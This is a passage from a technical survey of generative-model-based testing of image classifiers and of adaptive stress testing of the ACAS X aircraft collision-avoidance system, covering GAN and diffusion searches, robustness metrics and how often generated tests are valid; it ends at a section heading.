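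The formula requires only that the classifier's answer change, but the correct answer may have changed too. One GAN generated all ten digits, so a search that starts from a 5 can end at a genuine 3. In a pilot study, people judged that 88% of the images made against the random forest and 71% of those made against LeNet looked handwritten, but these judgments didn't cover which digit each image showed. In another experiment, on photographs of churches and towers, the search sometimes got the answer "tower" by turning a tree into a tower, in which case the classifier may well have been right.

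### Searching within one class

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dealt with this by telling the generator what to draw. Their GAN is class-conditional, meaning that the generator takes a label *y* along with *z*. The search for an image of class *y* that the target classifies as *t* tries to make this sum small:

L = −log m(t | G(z, y)) + λ₁ · (how far z strays from a random start) − λ₂ · log c(y | G(z, y))

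The first term shrinks as the target model becomes more confident in the wrong class. The second keeps *z* near a randomly chosen starting point, because otherwise every search might end at the same image. The third is small when *c*, another classifier trained along with the GAN, still classifies the image as *y*. Checking the target against *c* helps only if the two make different mistakes.

Five online workers labelled each image or marked it as not legitimate, and their majority vote was final. On real digits, this vote matched the correct label 99.6% of the time.

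Two of the target models had certificates guaranteeing that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool the first on at most 35.0% of digits and the second on at most 5.8%. Song and colleagues report success rates of 86.6% and 88.8% against them. These results don't contradict the certificates, because the new images weren't small changes to existing digits. Against the adversarially trained digit network of Madry and colleagues, the success rate was 85.2%, compared with 10.4% for the best pixel attack published at the time.

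These rates differ from the usual attack success rates. For the certified models, the team collected 1,000 images per digit that the model had already misread, then asked people which digit each one showed. So 88.8% is the share of apparent failures that were valid, and it gives little information about how often the model fails. For images meant to show a 1, the share was only 57.3%.

The images that passed the human check seem to be fair tests. A network with the same architecture as Madry's, but without the adversarial training, classified 95.1% of them correctly, so most of the failures were specific to Madry's trained network and not caused by illegible digits. The images still looked a little artificial. In one comparison, workers shown a generated image next to a real digit picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

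### Changing features inside the generator

Both searches change only the generator's input. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, also changed what happens inside it. They used BigGAN, a class-conditional GAN trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which produced images of 512 by 512 pixels. Its generator has 18 layers, and each layer passes a large set of numbers, its activations, to the next. The search adds a small adjustment pᵢ to the output of layer *i*:

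g′ᵢ(a) = gᵢ(a) + pᵢ,

where *a* is what the layer receives. The remaining layers then run as usual on the adjusted numbers.

The generator's early layers mostly determine large-scale features such as an object's shape and position, while later ones handle edges, colours and materials. If an early adjustment moves a dog to the left, the later layers draw fur and grass to fit the new position. Thousands of pixels change, but the picture still makes sense. The 2021 experiments adjusted only the first six layers.

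The search starts with all adjustments at zero and follows the target model's gradient to reduce

L(p) = (highest confidence in any class except t) − (confidence in t) + c.

L falls below zero once the model scores the wrong class *t* higher than every other class by more than the margin *c*. Each test took 0.8 minutes on average.

### How the label is kept

The method assumes that BigGAN generates an image of the class it is given, and that a small total adjustment doesn't turn the object into something else. The adjustments grow slowly from zero, so they should still be small when the model first fails, but the search sets no strict limit on their total size.

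An earlier paper, *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020), used human judges to check both assumptions. Five judges first voted on whether an unaltered BigGAN image showed the intended class. If a majority said it did, the judges in that majority voted on the altered version. According to the 2021 paper, about 80% of the altered images kept their label.

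The first vote went worse than that figure suggests. In an average experiment, the judges rejected 53 of 192 unaltered images (28%), although the classifier had already recognised every one as the intended class. If both rates applied to the 2021 study, only about 58% of its tests (0.72 × 0.80) would be valid. The estimate is rough because that study used different BigGAN weights and just 16 classes, which BigGAN may generate better than most.

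### Planted faults

To test whether the search could reveal known weaknesses, Dunn and colleagues planted eight. They retrained classifiers on small, skewed collections of photographs. One network, for example, learned to classify images as "palace" when the sky was clear and "castle" when it was cloudy. They generated 100 tests in each direction, such as from palace to castle and from castle to palace, and counted those in which the irrelevant feature, such as the sky, had visibly changed as expected from the planted weakness.

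| Classes | Feature the faulty network relied on | First class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf / husky | Snow / grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace / castle | Clear / cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen / monitor | Switched on / off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver / ballpoint pen | Slopes down / up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug / cup | Handle on right / left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp / volcano | Strong / weak colours | 94% | 88% |
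| German shepherd / golden retriever | Tongue in / out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange / lemon | Leaves / no leaves | 69% | 11% |

The team compares these rates with 0%, since a tiny pixel change can't move a handle or bring in clouds. A stricter comparison would be with a network without the fault. BigGAN's castle images may tend to have cloudier skies anyway, in which case some clouds would appear whatever the network relied on. The team also did the counting themselves and admit it was partly subjective.

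### What pixel-level tests missed

The search also worked on an unmodified model, EfficientNet-B4, which was among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers of its time. The team produced at least 200 failures for every pair of classes they tried. These failures had no simple explanation like the cloudy sky, so they show that the model can fail on such images but not which feature caused the errors.

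The 1,000 altered images that the team measured all lay outside the usual pixel limits, so a pixel attack couldn't have produced them, though it might still have exposed the same underlying weakness. To check, the team ran tests made for EfficientNet on two networks adversarially trained against pixel changes. If the weakness were the same, this training should help as much with these tests as with pixel attacks.

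The two networks' resistance to pixel-level changes did not carry over to the BigGAN tests. They classified 56% and 53% of the pixel-level tests correctly, close to their accuracy on ordinary photographs (57.9% and 55.5%), but only 27% and 24% of the BigGAN tests. Invalid tests explain only some of the drop. Even if 42% of the BigGAN tests were invalid and the first network got all of those wrong, its score would fall from 56% only to about 32%. The gap was narrower for tests made against an ordinary ResNet50, a widely used image classifier with the same architecture as the two trained networks. On those tests, the two networks scored 36% and 32% at the pixel level, and 25% and 22% with BigGAN.

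The 2020 experiments suggest something worse, that adversarial training can weaken a model against large-scale changes. Dunn and colleagues measured the average adjustment needed to fool each classifier, so higher numbers mean more robust:

| Classifier | First six layers (shape, position) | Last six layers (texture, edges) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 89 | 7.4 |
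| ResNet50, adversarial training, version 1 | 33 | 141 |
| ResNet50, adversarial training, version 2 | 29 | 102 |

Adversarial training made ResNet50 at least 13 times harder to fool with fine changes but almost three times easier to fool with coarse ones. The team thinks this happens because ordinary classifiers rely mostly on texture, and adversarial training pushes them towards shapes and layout, where they also pick up unreliable cues. On handwritten digits, the training neither helped nor hurt against coarse changes. For photographs, at least, high accuracy under pixel attacks is poor evidence that a model can handle changes in shape or position.

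### Measuring robustness by latent distance

The average distance in Zhao's digit experiment was a simple robustness score. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis developed the idea into a set of metrics in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (2020). They trained a separate generative model for each class, so that moving through latent space shouldn't turn one class into another. The simplest metrics are the target model's accuracy on newly generated images and on real images that have been encoded and regenerated. The others involve disturbing the latent vector.

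The metrics assume that each entry of *z* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Adding noise of size ε would raise the variance to 1 + ε² and produce vectors that the generator rarely met in training. Buzhinsky and colleagues therefore shrink the result:

z′ = (z + ε·δ) / √(1 + ε²),

where δ is a fresh random vector. The variance is then 1 again. For a worst-case test, a gradient search replaces the random noise with a chosen change Δ:

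z′ = z / √(1 + ε²) + Δ.

The size of the change Δ is ‖Δ‖/√n, where ‖Δ‖ is its length and n is its number of entries. Random noise is more likely to produce something near a short Δ than a long one, so this measure ranks changes by how probable they are.

Take a hypothetical latent vector with four entries, *z* = (1, −2, 0.5, 1), and let ε be 0.75. Then √(1 + ε²) is 1.25, and dividing *z* by this gives (0.8, −1.6, 0.4, 0.8). Suppose the smallest change that makes the target fail is Δ = (0.2, 0, −0.2, 0.1). Adding it gives (1, −1.6, 0.2, 0.9). The length of Δ is √(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.3, so the latent distance is 0.3/√4 = 0.15.

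If three other images have distances of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12, the average across all four is 0.10. This average is the paper's "latent adversarial severity", and a higher value means a more robust model. Latent adversarial accuracy is the share of images whose distance exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, two of the four images exceed it, so the accuracy is 50%. As with pixel attacks, a weak search makes both figures too high.

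In their experiments on photographs, latent robustness was associated with ordinary accuracy and not with robustness to pixel changes. Training one male-or-female face classifier on images with added noise made it about 3.5 times as robust to pixel changes as a plainly trained one (0.0143 against 0.0041), but its latent severity was slightly lower (0.0837 against 0.0907), and so was its accuracy (96.8% against 97.5%). Together with Dunn's results, this is fairly good evidence that the two kinds of robustness are different. The evidence is weaker because the smallest latent changes did not always give clean pictures. With ε at 0.5, about half of the pictures found for the face classifiers had visible flaws, though raising ε to 1 improved them.

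### Why distances from two GANs can't be compared

The distance between two latent vectors depends on how a particular generator happens to arrange its images. For example, if the latent vectors have two entries and fill a disc, each ring of the disc can be rotated around the centre by a different angle. A second generator that undoes this twist before drawing would produce exactly the same images with the same probabilities, but two images whose vectors were close together in the first space might have vectors far apart in the second.

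In their digit experiments, Zhao and colleagues used latent vectors with 64 entries, so LeNet's average distance of 1.61 becomes 1.61/8, or about 0.20, on the scaled measure. Buzhinsky and colleagues also used 64 entries, and one of their classifiers, with the same 98.7% accuracy as LeNet, scored between 0.34 and 0.37 when the search started from real digits. This higher score doesn't show that their classifier is more robust, because the two papers used different searches and generative models. Zhao's single GAN could drift from one digit to another, but Buzhinsky's use of separate models prevented this.

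Even with a single generative model, the choice of starting images can change how classifiers rank. Buzhinsky's team trained five classifiers to tell bedrooms from churches. At ε = 1, the classifier with ordinary training had the highest severity (0.0952) when the search started from real photographs, but the third highest when it started from generated images. Latent distances can rank models tested with the same generator, search and starting images, but the ranking may change with a different generator.

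### What a GAN never learned to draw

A search can't find a failure on an image the generator can't produce. GANs often leave out parts of their training data, a problem called mode dropping. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* by running an object-labelling network on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced images with too few people, cars and fences.

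When the team had the GAN reconstruct a real photograph with a large human figure in front, it left the figure out rather than drawing it badly. A classifier that fails whenever someone stands in front of a church could therefore pass every test made with this GAN, and the pictures would look fine to anyone checking them.

GANs differ in what they leave out or generate too rarely. Bau and colleagues compared three GANs trained on the same bedroom photographs, using a score that is zero when the generated objects match the real ones. The GANs scored 428.4, 85.2 and 22.6, and even the best generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. A tester could run the search with more than one GAN, but if they were all trained on the same photographs, as these three were, the search would still miss anything absent from those photographs.

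BigGAN also has gaps in what it can generate. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) found that the BigGAN-deep version produced very little variety for some ImageNet classes, including odometers, rapeseed and space bars. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) trained a classifier on BigGAN-deep's images and tested it on real photographs. Its accuracy was 27.9% lower on one measure and 41.6% lower on another than when training on real data, so the generated images lacked a good deal of what a classifier needs to learn.

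A gap in what the GAN generates probably hid one of the planted faults. The orange-and-lemon network relied on leaves in both directions, but 69% of tests starting from oranges revealed this, compared with only 11% of those starting from lemons. Dunn's team thinks this is because BigGAN rarely generates lemons surrounded by leaves. They argue that a GAN only has to cover enough of the data for the search to find some faults, which is fair as long as the search finds something. In their 2020 paper, they warn testers not to rely on the method alone.

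Dunn's search also misses some failures because it starts only from generated images that the target classifies correctly. If the generator produces an unusual but valid image of a palace and the target misclassifies it before the search begins, that failure isn't counted.

### What diffusion models have changed

Many newer test generators use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and create a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps. Testers can search the latent space of these models too. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes a common method that runs the denoising process backwards to find an image's latent code, then adjusts the code using the gradient of the classifier's loss.

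*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces another method, HyNeA. It leaves the diffusion model fixed and attaches a second network that adjusts the model's internal activations, much as Dunn's method adjusts BigGAN's. For each test, HyNeA trains this second network for up to 2,500 steps to make the target give a chosen wrong answer while keeping the image close to the first version.

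HyNeA found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than a search of a StyleGAN's latent space and an older diffusion method, in a similar running time, on ImageNet objects, faces and road scenes. People also rated its images as up to 90% more realistic. Diffusion alone can't explain the improvement, because the older method used it too. HyNeA also penalises pixel changes, which probably helps to keep the label correct but steers the search away from the large movements that made Dunn's tests interesting.

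Diffusion models still take a lot of computation to run and are hard to control, so researchers still search GANs. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) compared two ways of keeping a StyleGAN's latent vectors in a well-behaved region. Mixing the vectors of two images found more faults than random sampling and produced images that were more varied and more often valid. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) avoids a long search by pairing each starting image with examples from other classes and making one controlled move towards each example.

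Better pictures make it easier for people to judge whether a test is fair, but the tests still depend on the generator's training data. HyNeA's road scenes came from a diffusion model trained on real driving images, so the tests may leave out situations that were missing from its training data.

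## How many generated tests are valid

A generated image can show that a model failed only if someone knows the correct answer for that image. Software testers call the difficulty of determining the correct answer the oracle problem. Ordinary test sets avoid it because people have already labelled them, but a new image has no label. Most generators change an image whose label is known and assume that the label still applies.

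That assumption can fail in two ways. The image may no longer show a digit, so no answer would be right. Or it may show a different digit, as when a 3 gradually turns into an 8. If the target model then answers "8", the test counts as a failure even though the model is right.

The target model gives no warning when an input is invalid. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) contrast a square-root function, which can reject a negative number, with an animal classifier, which will name some animal even when it receives a picture of a car. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. The input needn't look realistic, so an obviously edited photograph of a dog is valid if a person can still recognize the dog.

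### What people saw in the images

Riccio and Tonella ran five generators against classifiers for MNIST digits, ImageNet photographs and SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street pictures. Each generator produced 100 apparent failures for each digit set, all meant to show a 5, and 20 for ImageNet, all meant to show a pizza. The team recruited 220 online workers and had two of them label each image or mark it as outside the task, then dropped the images on which the two disagreed.

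In each cell below, the first figure is the share of images that people considered valid, and the second is the share of valid images that kept their label.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Adds faint noise to the pixels | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| DeepXplore | Adds patches or changes the brightness | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
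| Sinvad | Shifts a latent vector | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations (Dunn's method) | Adjusts activations inside a GAN | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | Moves points on the digit's outline | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not applicable |

On MNIST, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations almost always produced a readable digit, but in more than 40% of cases it was no longer a 5. On SVHN, only about 6 of Sinvad's 100 apparent failures were images that people agreed still showed a 5. A tester who checked only whether the images looked like house numbers would have accepted 67 of the 100.

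DLFuzz's 50% on SVHN is odd, because faint noise shouldn't turn half of the fives into other digits. Many house numbers are blurry and show neighbouring digits, so the workers may have had trouble with the originals too. The two workers disagreed on 27% of all SVHN images and on half of Sinvad's ImageNet images. Dropping the images they disagreed on probably makes the generators look better than they are.

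### Why steering towards errors produces ambiguous images

Many searches steer by the target's confidence. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, for example, minimise

f(x) = (confidence in the expected class) − (highest confidence in any other class),

which drops below zero when the target gives a different answer. For a picture of a 3, a search can lower this number by finding a flaw in the target, or by making the picture look less like a 3 and more like an 8. The formula rewards both equally. A good classifier's confidence mostly follows what the picture shows, so changing the digit is often the easier route.

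The better the target model, the less a tester can trust the raw count of failures. In a hypothetical example, a generator alters 1,000 digits and changes the correct label of 50, and the test records all 50 as failures. If the target misreads 1% of the other 950, there are about 10 real failures, so only one in six apparent failures is real. If it misreads 20%, there are 190 real failures among 240 apparent ones, or 79%. In an earlier study, Riccio and Tonella found that apparent failures were more likely to be invalid when the target was a high-quality model.

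More direct evidence comes from Mimicry, the tool in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024). It searches a StyleGAN's latent space for images halfway between two classes, by minimising

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the target's probabilities for the original class and its closest rival. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.11, and a tie gives 0. About 20 online workers per data set judged a sample of ten images from each tool. On MNIST, they recognised some digit in Mimicry's images 97% of the time, but they saw the original digit only 46% of the time and the rival 42%. People split almost evenly on images that the search had chosen because the classifier was undecided. In such cases the classifier's doubt is reasonable.

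*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) also reports that generators that find more failures tend to produce less natural images. The researchers ran four generators on 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured the visual change with LPIPS rather than human raters. LPIPS compares how a trained network represents two images, and the score is 0 when they match.

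DeepFault, a generator that activates neurons associated with errors, fooled the target on 1% of MNIST images, 43% of ImageNet images and 90% of CIFAR-10 images. Visual change, measured by LPIPS, rose with the success rate, from 0.17 to 0.44 to 0.61. Sinvad's success rate on ImageNet was 100% because it produced invalid images, such as plain black pictures. AdvGAN was an exception on MNIST, where it had the highest success rate (99.1%) and the smallest visual change (0.12), but its success rate on ImageNet was only 32%.

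LPIPS is a weak substitute for a person's judgment of whether a test is valid, because it measures distance from the original image. A legible digit that looks unlike the original would score badly, and an image in which a small stroke turns a 3 into an 8 might score well.

### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

A variational autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the vectors close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so a tester can alter a vector and decode the result. Autoencoders are usually easier to train than GANs but produce blurrier images.

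Maryam and colleagues used the same search to compare autoencoders, GANs and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. For each task, each generator supplied 100 starting images, and the search discarded any that the target already misclassified. It then maintained a population of 25 latent vectors for each remaining image. In each round, it kept the vectors that came closest to fooling the target and replaced the rest with mixed and randomly altered versions of them. It stopped at the first apparent failure or after 250 rounds. The team recruited 364 online workers, two for each image.

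The table gives the number of confirmed failures per 100 starting images. A failure is confirmed if both workers considered the image valid and it had kept its label. The first number is for small random changes and the second is for changes ten times larger.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 / 36 | 5 / 42 | 6 / 12 |
| SVHN | 7 / 8 | 5 / 15 | 15 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 29 / 37 |
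| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 / 9 | 23 / 23 | 39 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 21 / 15 | 36 / 44 | 65 / 63 |

With the larger changes, at least 97% of each generator's searches ended in an apparent failure, so the raw success rate is almost useless for judging which generator is better. The workers confirmed 363 of those 1,104 apparent failures (33%). With the smaller changes, they confirmed 271 of 715 (38%). These rates use a stricter standard than Riccio and Tonella's, because an image on which the workers disagreed counts as unconfirmed.

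The GAN gave the most confirmed failures on both digit sets when the changes were large, with the autoencoder close behind on MNIST. The diffusion model was clearly best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The autoencoder did badly on ImageNet even before the search began, when the target recognised only 14 of its 100 teddy bear images and 25 of its 100 pizza images.

This doesn't prove that diffusion is a better method than a GAN, because the models also differed in their training data and inputs. Stable Diffusion had been trained on a huge collection of pictures before the team adapted it to each task, and a text prompt guided its output. The GANs and autoencoders were trained only on the target's training data. A tester choosing a tool can still benefit from Stable Diffusion's advantage, whatever its cause.

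On ImageNet, the diffusion model took 1.9 seconds to generate an image and the GAN took 0.02 seconds. For teddy bears with large changes, each search therefore spent roughly 5 minutes generating images with the diffusion model, against 14 seconds with the GAN. But the workers confirmed 46 of the diffusion model's 87 apparent failures and only 23 of the GAN's 85, so they wasted less time checking the diffusion model's images.

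Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger changes harm validity or labels. They attribute this to the prompts and class labels, and to a rule that keeps latent vectors within the range seen in training. The finding qualifies the trade-off between realism and fault-finding but does not refute it, because the search stops at the first failure and larger changes mostly reach that failure sooner. The effect also varied by task. For the diffusion model on SVHN, larger changes raised apparent failures from 66 to 95 but reduced confirmed ones from 15 to 4.

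The search method matters as well as the generator. Maryam's GAN for ImageNet was BigGAN, and only about half of its valid pizza images were still pizzas. Dunn's Feature Perturbations also used BigGAN, yet Riccio and Tonella's workers accepted all 20 of its pizza images. Its gradual adjustments may preserve the label better. But 20 images is a small sample, and a method that kept the label only 86% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The studies also used different classifiers, and Maryam's workers had more wrong classes to choose from.

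### Truncating the latent space

A tester can make a GAN's images more typical by moving their latent vectors towards the average, a technique called truncation. StyleGAN first turns its random input into an intermediate vector *w*. If w̄ is the average of these vectors, truncation replaces *w* with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where ψ is between 0 and 1. If ψ is 1, nothing changes. If *w* is (3, −1), the average is (1, 1) and ψ is 0.6, the new vector is (2.2, −0.2). GANs see many examples near the average during training and few far from it, so they usually draw the nearby ones better.

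Merabishvili and colleagues measured the effect on 25 apparent failures per setting, which they made by mixing the vectors of two classes. Two assessors judged whether each image was a valid example of its intended class, so they checked validity and label together. Variety is the average LPIPS distance between accepted images.

| ψ | MNIST: accepted | MNIST: variety | CIFAR-10: accepted | CIFAR-10: variety |
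|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no truncation) | 11 of 25 | 0.194 | 13 of 25 | 0.424 |
| 0.8 | 16 of 25 | 0.215 | 16 of 25 | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 20 of 25 | 0.152 | 17 of 25 | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 17 of 25 | 0.143 | 16 of 25 | 0.338 |

Moderate truncation nearly doubled the acceptance rate on MNIST but made the images somewhat less varied. The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller, and the drop in acceptance between ψ = 0.6 and ψ = 0.5 is too small to mean much with 25 images. On Fashion-MNIST, the assessors accepted at least 23 of 25 images without truncation and at every fixed ψ, so truncation could improve the rate very little.

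Losing variety is a serious problem for this kind of test. An oddly written but legible 7 lies far from the average, and truncation tends to replace it with an ordinary one. The team therefore also tried lowering ψ separately for each starting vector, and only as far as necessary. On MNIST, this gave the highest variety of any setting (0.252) and 15 accepted images from 161 starting vectors, compared with 20 from 455 for a fixed ψ of 0.6. On CIFAR-10, it gave no more accepted images than using no truncation.

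Truncation can also find failures by itself. The team took images that the target classified correctly and lowered ψ until the target's answer changed. On Fashion-MNIST, only 93 starting vectors yielded 25 such images, and the assessors accepted all 25. These failures are striking because lowering ψ makes an image more typical.

### Automatic validators against human raters

Human checks are slow. Maryam's 364 workers judged about 1,800 images, with each worker judging ten. Once trained, an automatic validator can check any number of images, and Riccio and Tonella compared two validators with their human raters.

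Both validators are autoencoders trained on the same data as the target, and they reject an image that they rebuild badly. They differ in how they set the limit on rebuilding error. SelfOracle bases the limit on the errors for the training images, and in this study it used a limit that would reject only 0.01% of those images. DAIV uses the limit that best separates the training images from a second collection outside the task, such as clothing pictures for a digit classifier. A suitable second collection is hard to find for a set as varied as ImageNet.

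Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which they call a good match. But people had accepted 819 of the 914 images in the comparison, so a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them 90% of the time. SelfOracle caught 29 of the 95 invalid images and wrongly rejected 107 valid ones, while DAIV caught 40 and wrongly rejected 216.

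The validators did worst on DeepXplore's MNIST images. Both accepted all 18 invalid images, while SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 valid ones and DAIV rejected 65. MNIST digits have a plain black background, so the validators were bad at rebuilding any image with a slightly grey one, even though people could read the digit easily. Some of the invalid images were almost entirely black or white, which probably made them easy to rebuild.

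On SVHN, DeepJanus drew house numbers in black and white, and the validators rejected nearly all of them, including 46 that people could read. On ImageNet, the validators passed everything, including six images that people considered invalid. Their autoencoders had learned so many textures and edges that they could rebuild even an incoherent patchwork.

Like a GAN's discriminator, these validators don't check the label, so a 5 that has become a clear 8 should pass.

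### Larger photographs

There is little evidence on larger photographs. Riccio and Tonella tested one ImageNet class, Maryam and colleagues tested two, and the Mimicry study used ten, mostly fish and birds. Its workers recognised some class in 71% of their judgments of Mimicry's ImageNet images, but the original class in only 19%. They may have had trouble telling an electric ray from a stingray. Merabishvili and colleagues didn't try truncation on images larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

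Still, changed labels were common in Maryam's ImageNet tests, so the problem isn't confined to digits. Autoencoders were also weak on ImageNet, as they were on digits, both at generating tests and at validating them.

A newer paper, *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026), uses an object detector to check the label directly. The method starts with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model adds an object, a visual detail or a new background to the caption, and a diffusion model generates an image from it. If the detector doesn't find a dragonfly, the image is rejected. Of the images that pass, the method keeps the one with the highest loss on a relatively weak classifier, and then edits its caption again.

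The average accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers was 77.0% after one edit and 24.0% after three. On unedited generated images, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, so the images' artificial look doesn't explain the drop.

To test the detector, seven people judged whether the object appeared in 699 images made without using the detector. They agreed with the detector on 521. It would have rejected 99 images that did contain the object and passed 79 that didn't. The team also reports a figure of 84%, which they call recall in one place and precision in another. The counts imply that the detector caught a little over half of the images without the object if the figure is precision, but at most a fifth if it is recall.

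The search can also favour invalid images that the detector misses. An image that no longer shows the dragonfly is likely to have a high loss, so the final test set may contain a larger share of invalid images than the detector's error rate suggests.

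## Simulated aircraft and road traffic: finding likely failures and estimating how often they occur

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture, an automated car or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system acts repeatedly, and each action affects what happens next. Two aircraft may come dangerously close only because one turned early, the other began to climb a few seconds later, and a pilot was slow to respond to a warning. A tester who changes one thing at one moment would probably miss this, so the adversary has to choose a sequence of disturbances. These are things in the surroundings that the system under test doesn't control, such as a gust of wind or another driver's lane change.

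With ten possible disturbances at each of 50 steps, there are 10^50 possible sequences, far too many to try them all. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, narrows the search. The adversary chooses a disturbance at every step of a simulated run and receives a reward that depends on how the run went. In later runs, it more often repeats the choices that led to high rewards.

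The evaluator's job is partly easier than with generated images, because a rule can measure how close two aircraft came, but judging whether the test was fair is harder. An oncoming driver can always swerve across the road too late for any automated car to avoid a crash. An adversary rewarded only for causing failures, like those trained to beat Go programs, could keep producing such crashes. Testers can instead use records of how pilots and drivers normally behave to judge how likely each failure is.

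### Stress testing an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, the system already in use on large aircraft. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot to climb, descend or stay level, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The team defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

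The adversary's reward is

log p(x | s) at each step before the end,

R_E at the end, if the run ends in a near-collision,

−d at the end, if it doesn't.

Here p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance *x* in situation *s*, R_E is a fixed bonus, and *d* is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so unlikely disturbances reduce the reward. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the failure with the highest total is the most likely one. The distance *d* guides the search before it has found any failure, because a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 2,000.

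Suppose R_E is 100 and each run has three steps before the end. A near-collision whose disturbances have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 scores 100 − 3.7 = 96.3. A near-collision with probabilities 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 100 − 9.9 = 90.1. A run that ends in a 600-foot miss, with three disturbances of probability 0.5, scores −602.1. Any failure therefore scores higher than a clear miss, and more likely failures score higher than less likely ones.

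The team had ACAS X only as a compiled program and couldn't read or set its internal state. They got around this by searching over the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. A seed fixes every random event in a step, so the same seeds always replay the same encounter. The search builds a tree in which each branch adds one seed, and at each point it follows the branch with the highest value of

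Q + c · √(log N / n),

where *Q* is the average reward from that branch so far, *N* is the number of visits to the point, *n* is the number of visits to the branch, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried. On reaching a new point, the search finishes the run with random seeds and uses the total reward to update *Q* along the path. It also limits how quickly it adds new seeds, since otherwise it would hardly ever try the same one twice. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search, and it needs no neural network.

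### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues began with 100 two-aircraft encounters, whose starting positions came from a statistical model of radar records from US airspace. The adversary chose the pilots' own manoeuvres. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction to climb or descend, with a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three seconds for later ones, and the sensors had no noise. With 2,000 runs per encounter, the search found near-collisions in 18 of the 100. With three aircraft heading for the same point and 1,000 runs per encounter, it found them in 25 of 100. When the team compared the search with random simulation on two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time on a laptop, random simulation found no near-collisions.

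In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the other aircraft was already above when the pilot began to climb as instructed. Other failures required sudden, aggressive manoeuvres that pilots rarely make. A more worrying failure involved three aircraft. Aircraft exchange messages in pairs to settle which one climbs, and all three received conflicting messages. ACAS X then instructed them all to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, but it is reassuring that the search found a real weakness without any hint.

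The 18% figure is a poor estimate of how often ACAS X fails, because the search was looking for failures. A later prototype had near-collisions in 0.017% of about 6 million simulated encounters without an adversary, compared with 0.022% for TCAS. The probabilities the search assigns to its failures don't give a failure rate either. One encounter had a value of 5.3 × 10^−18, but this is a probability density for one exact sequence, and countless similar sequences could end the same way. Where the search found nothing, the team couldn't tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed a failure.

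The same method can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side on the same seeds and rewarded near-collisions that happened with only one of them. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each. They found 28 near-collisions, from 10 starting positions, that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39, from 22 starting positions. In some of the ACAS X failures, the aircraft were climbing or descending very fast. ACAS X warns later than TCAS to reduce unnecessary alerts, and in these cases the warning came too late. A designer could use these results to decide whether fewer unnecessary alerts justify the later warnings, which a single safety score wouldn't make possible.

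### Weighting each failure

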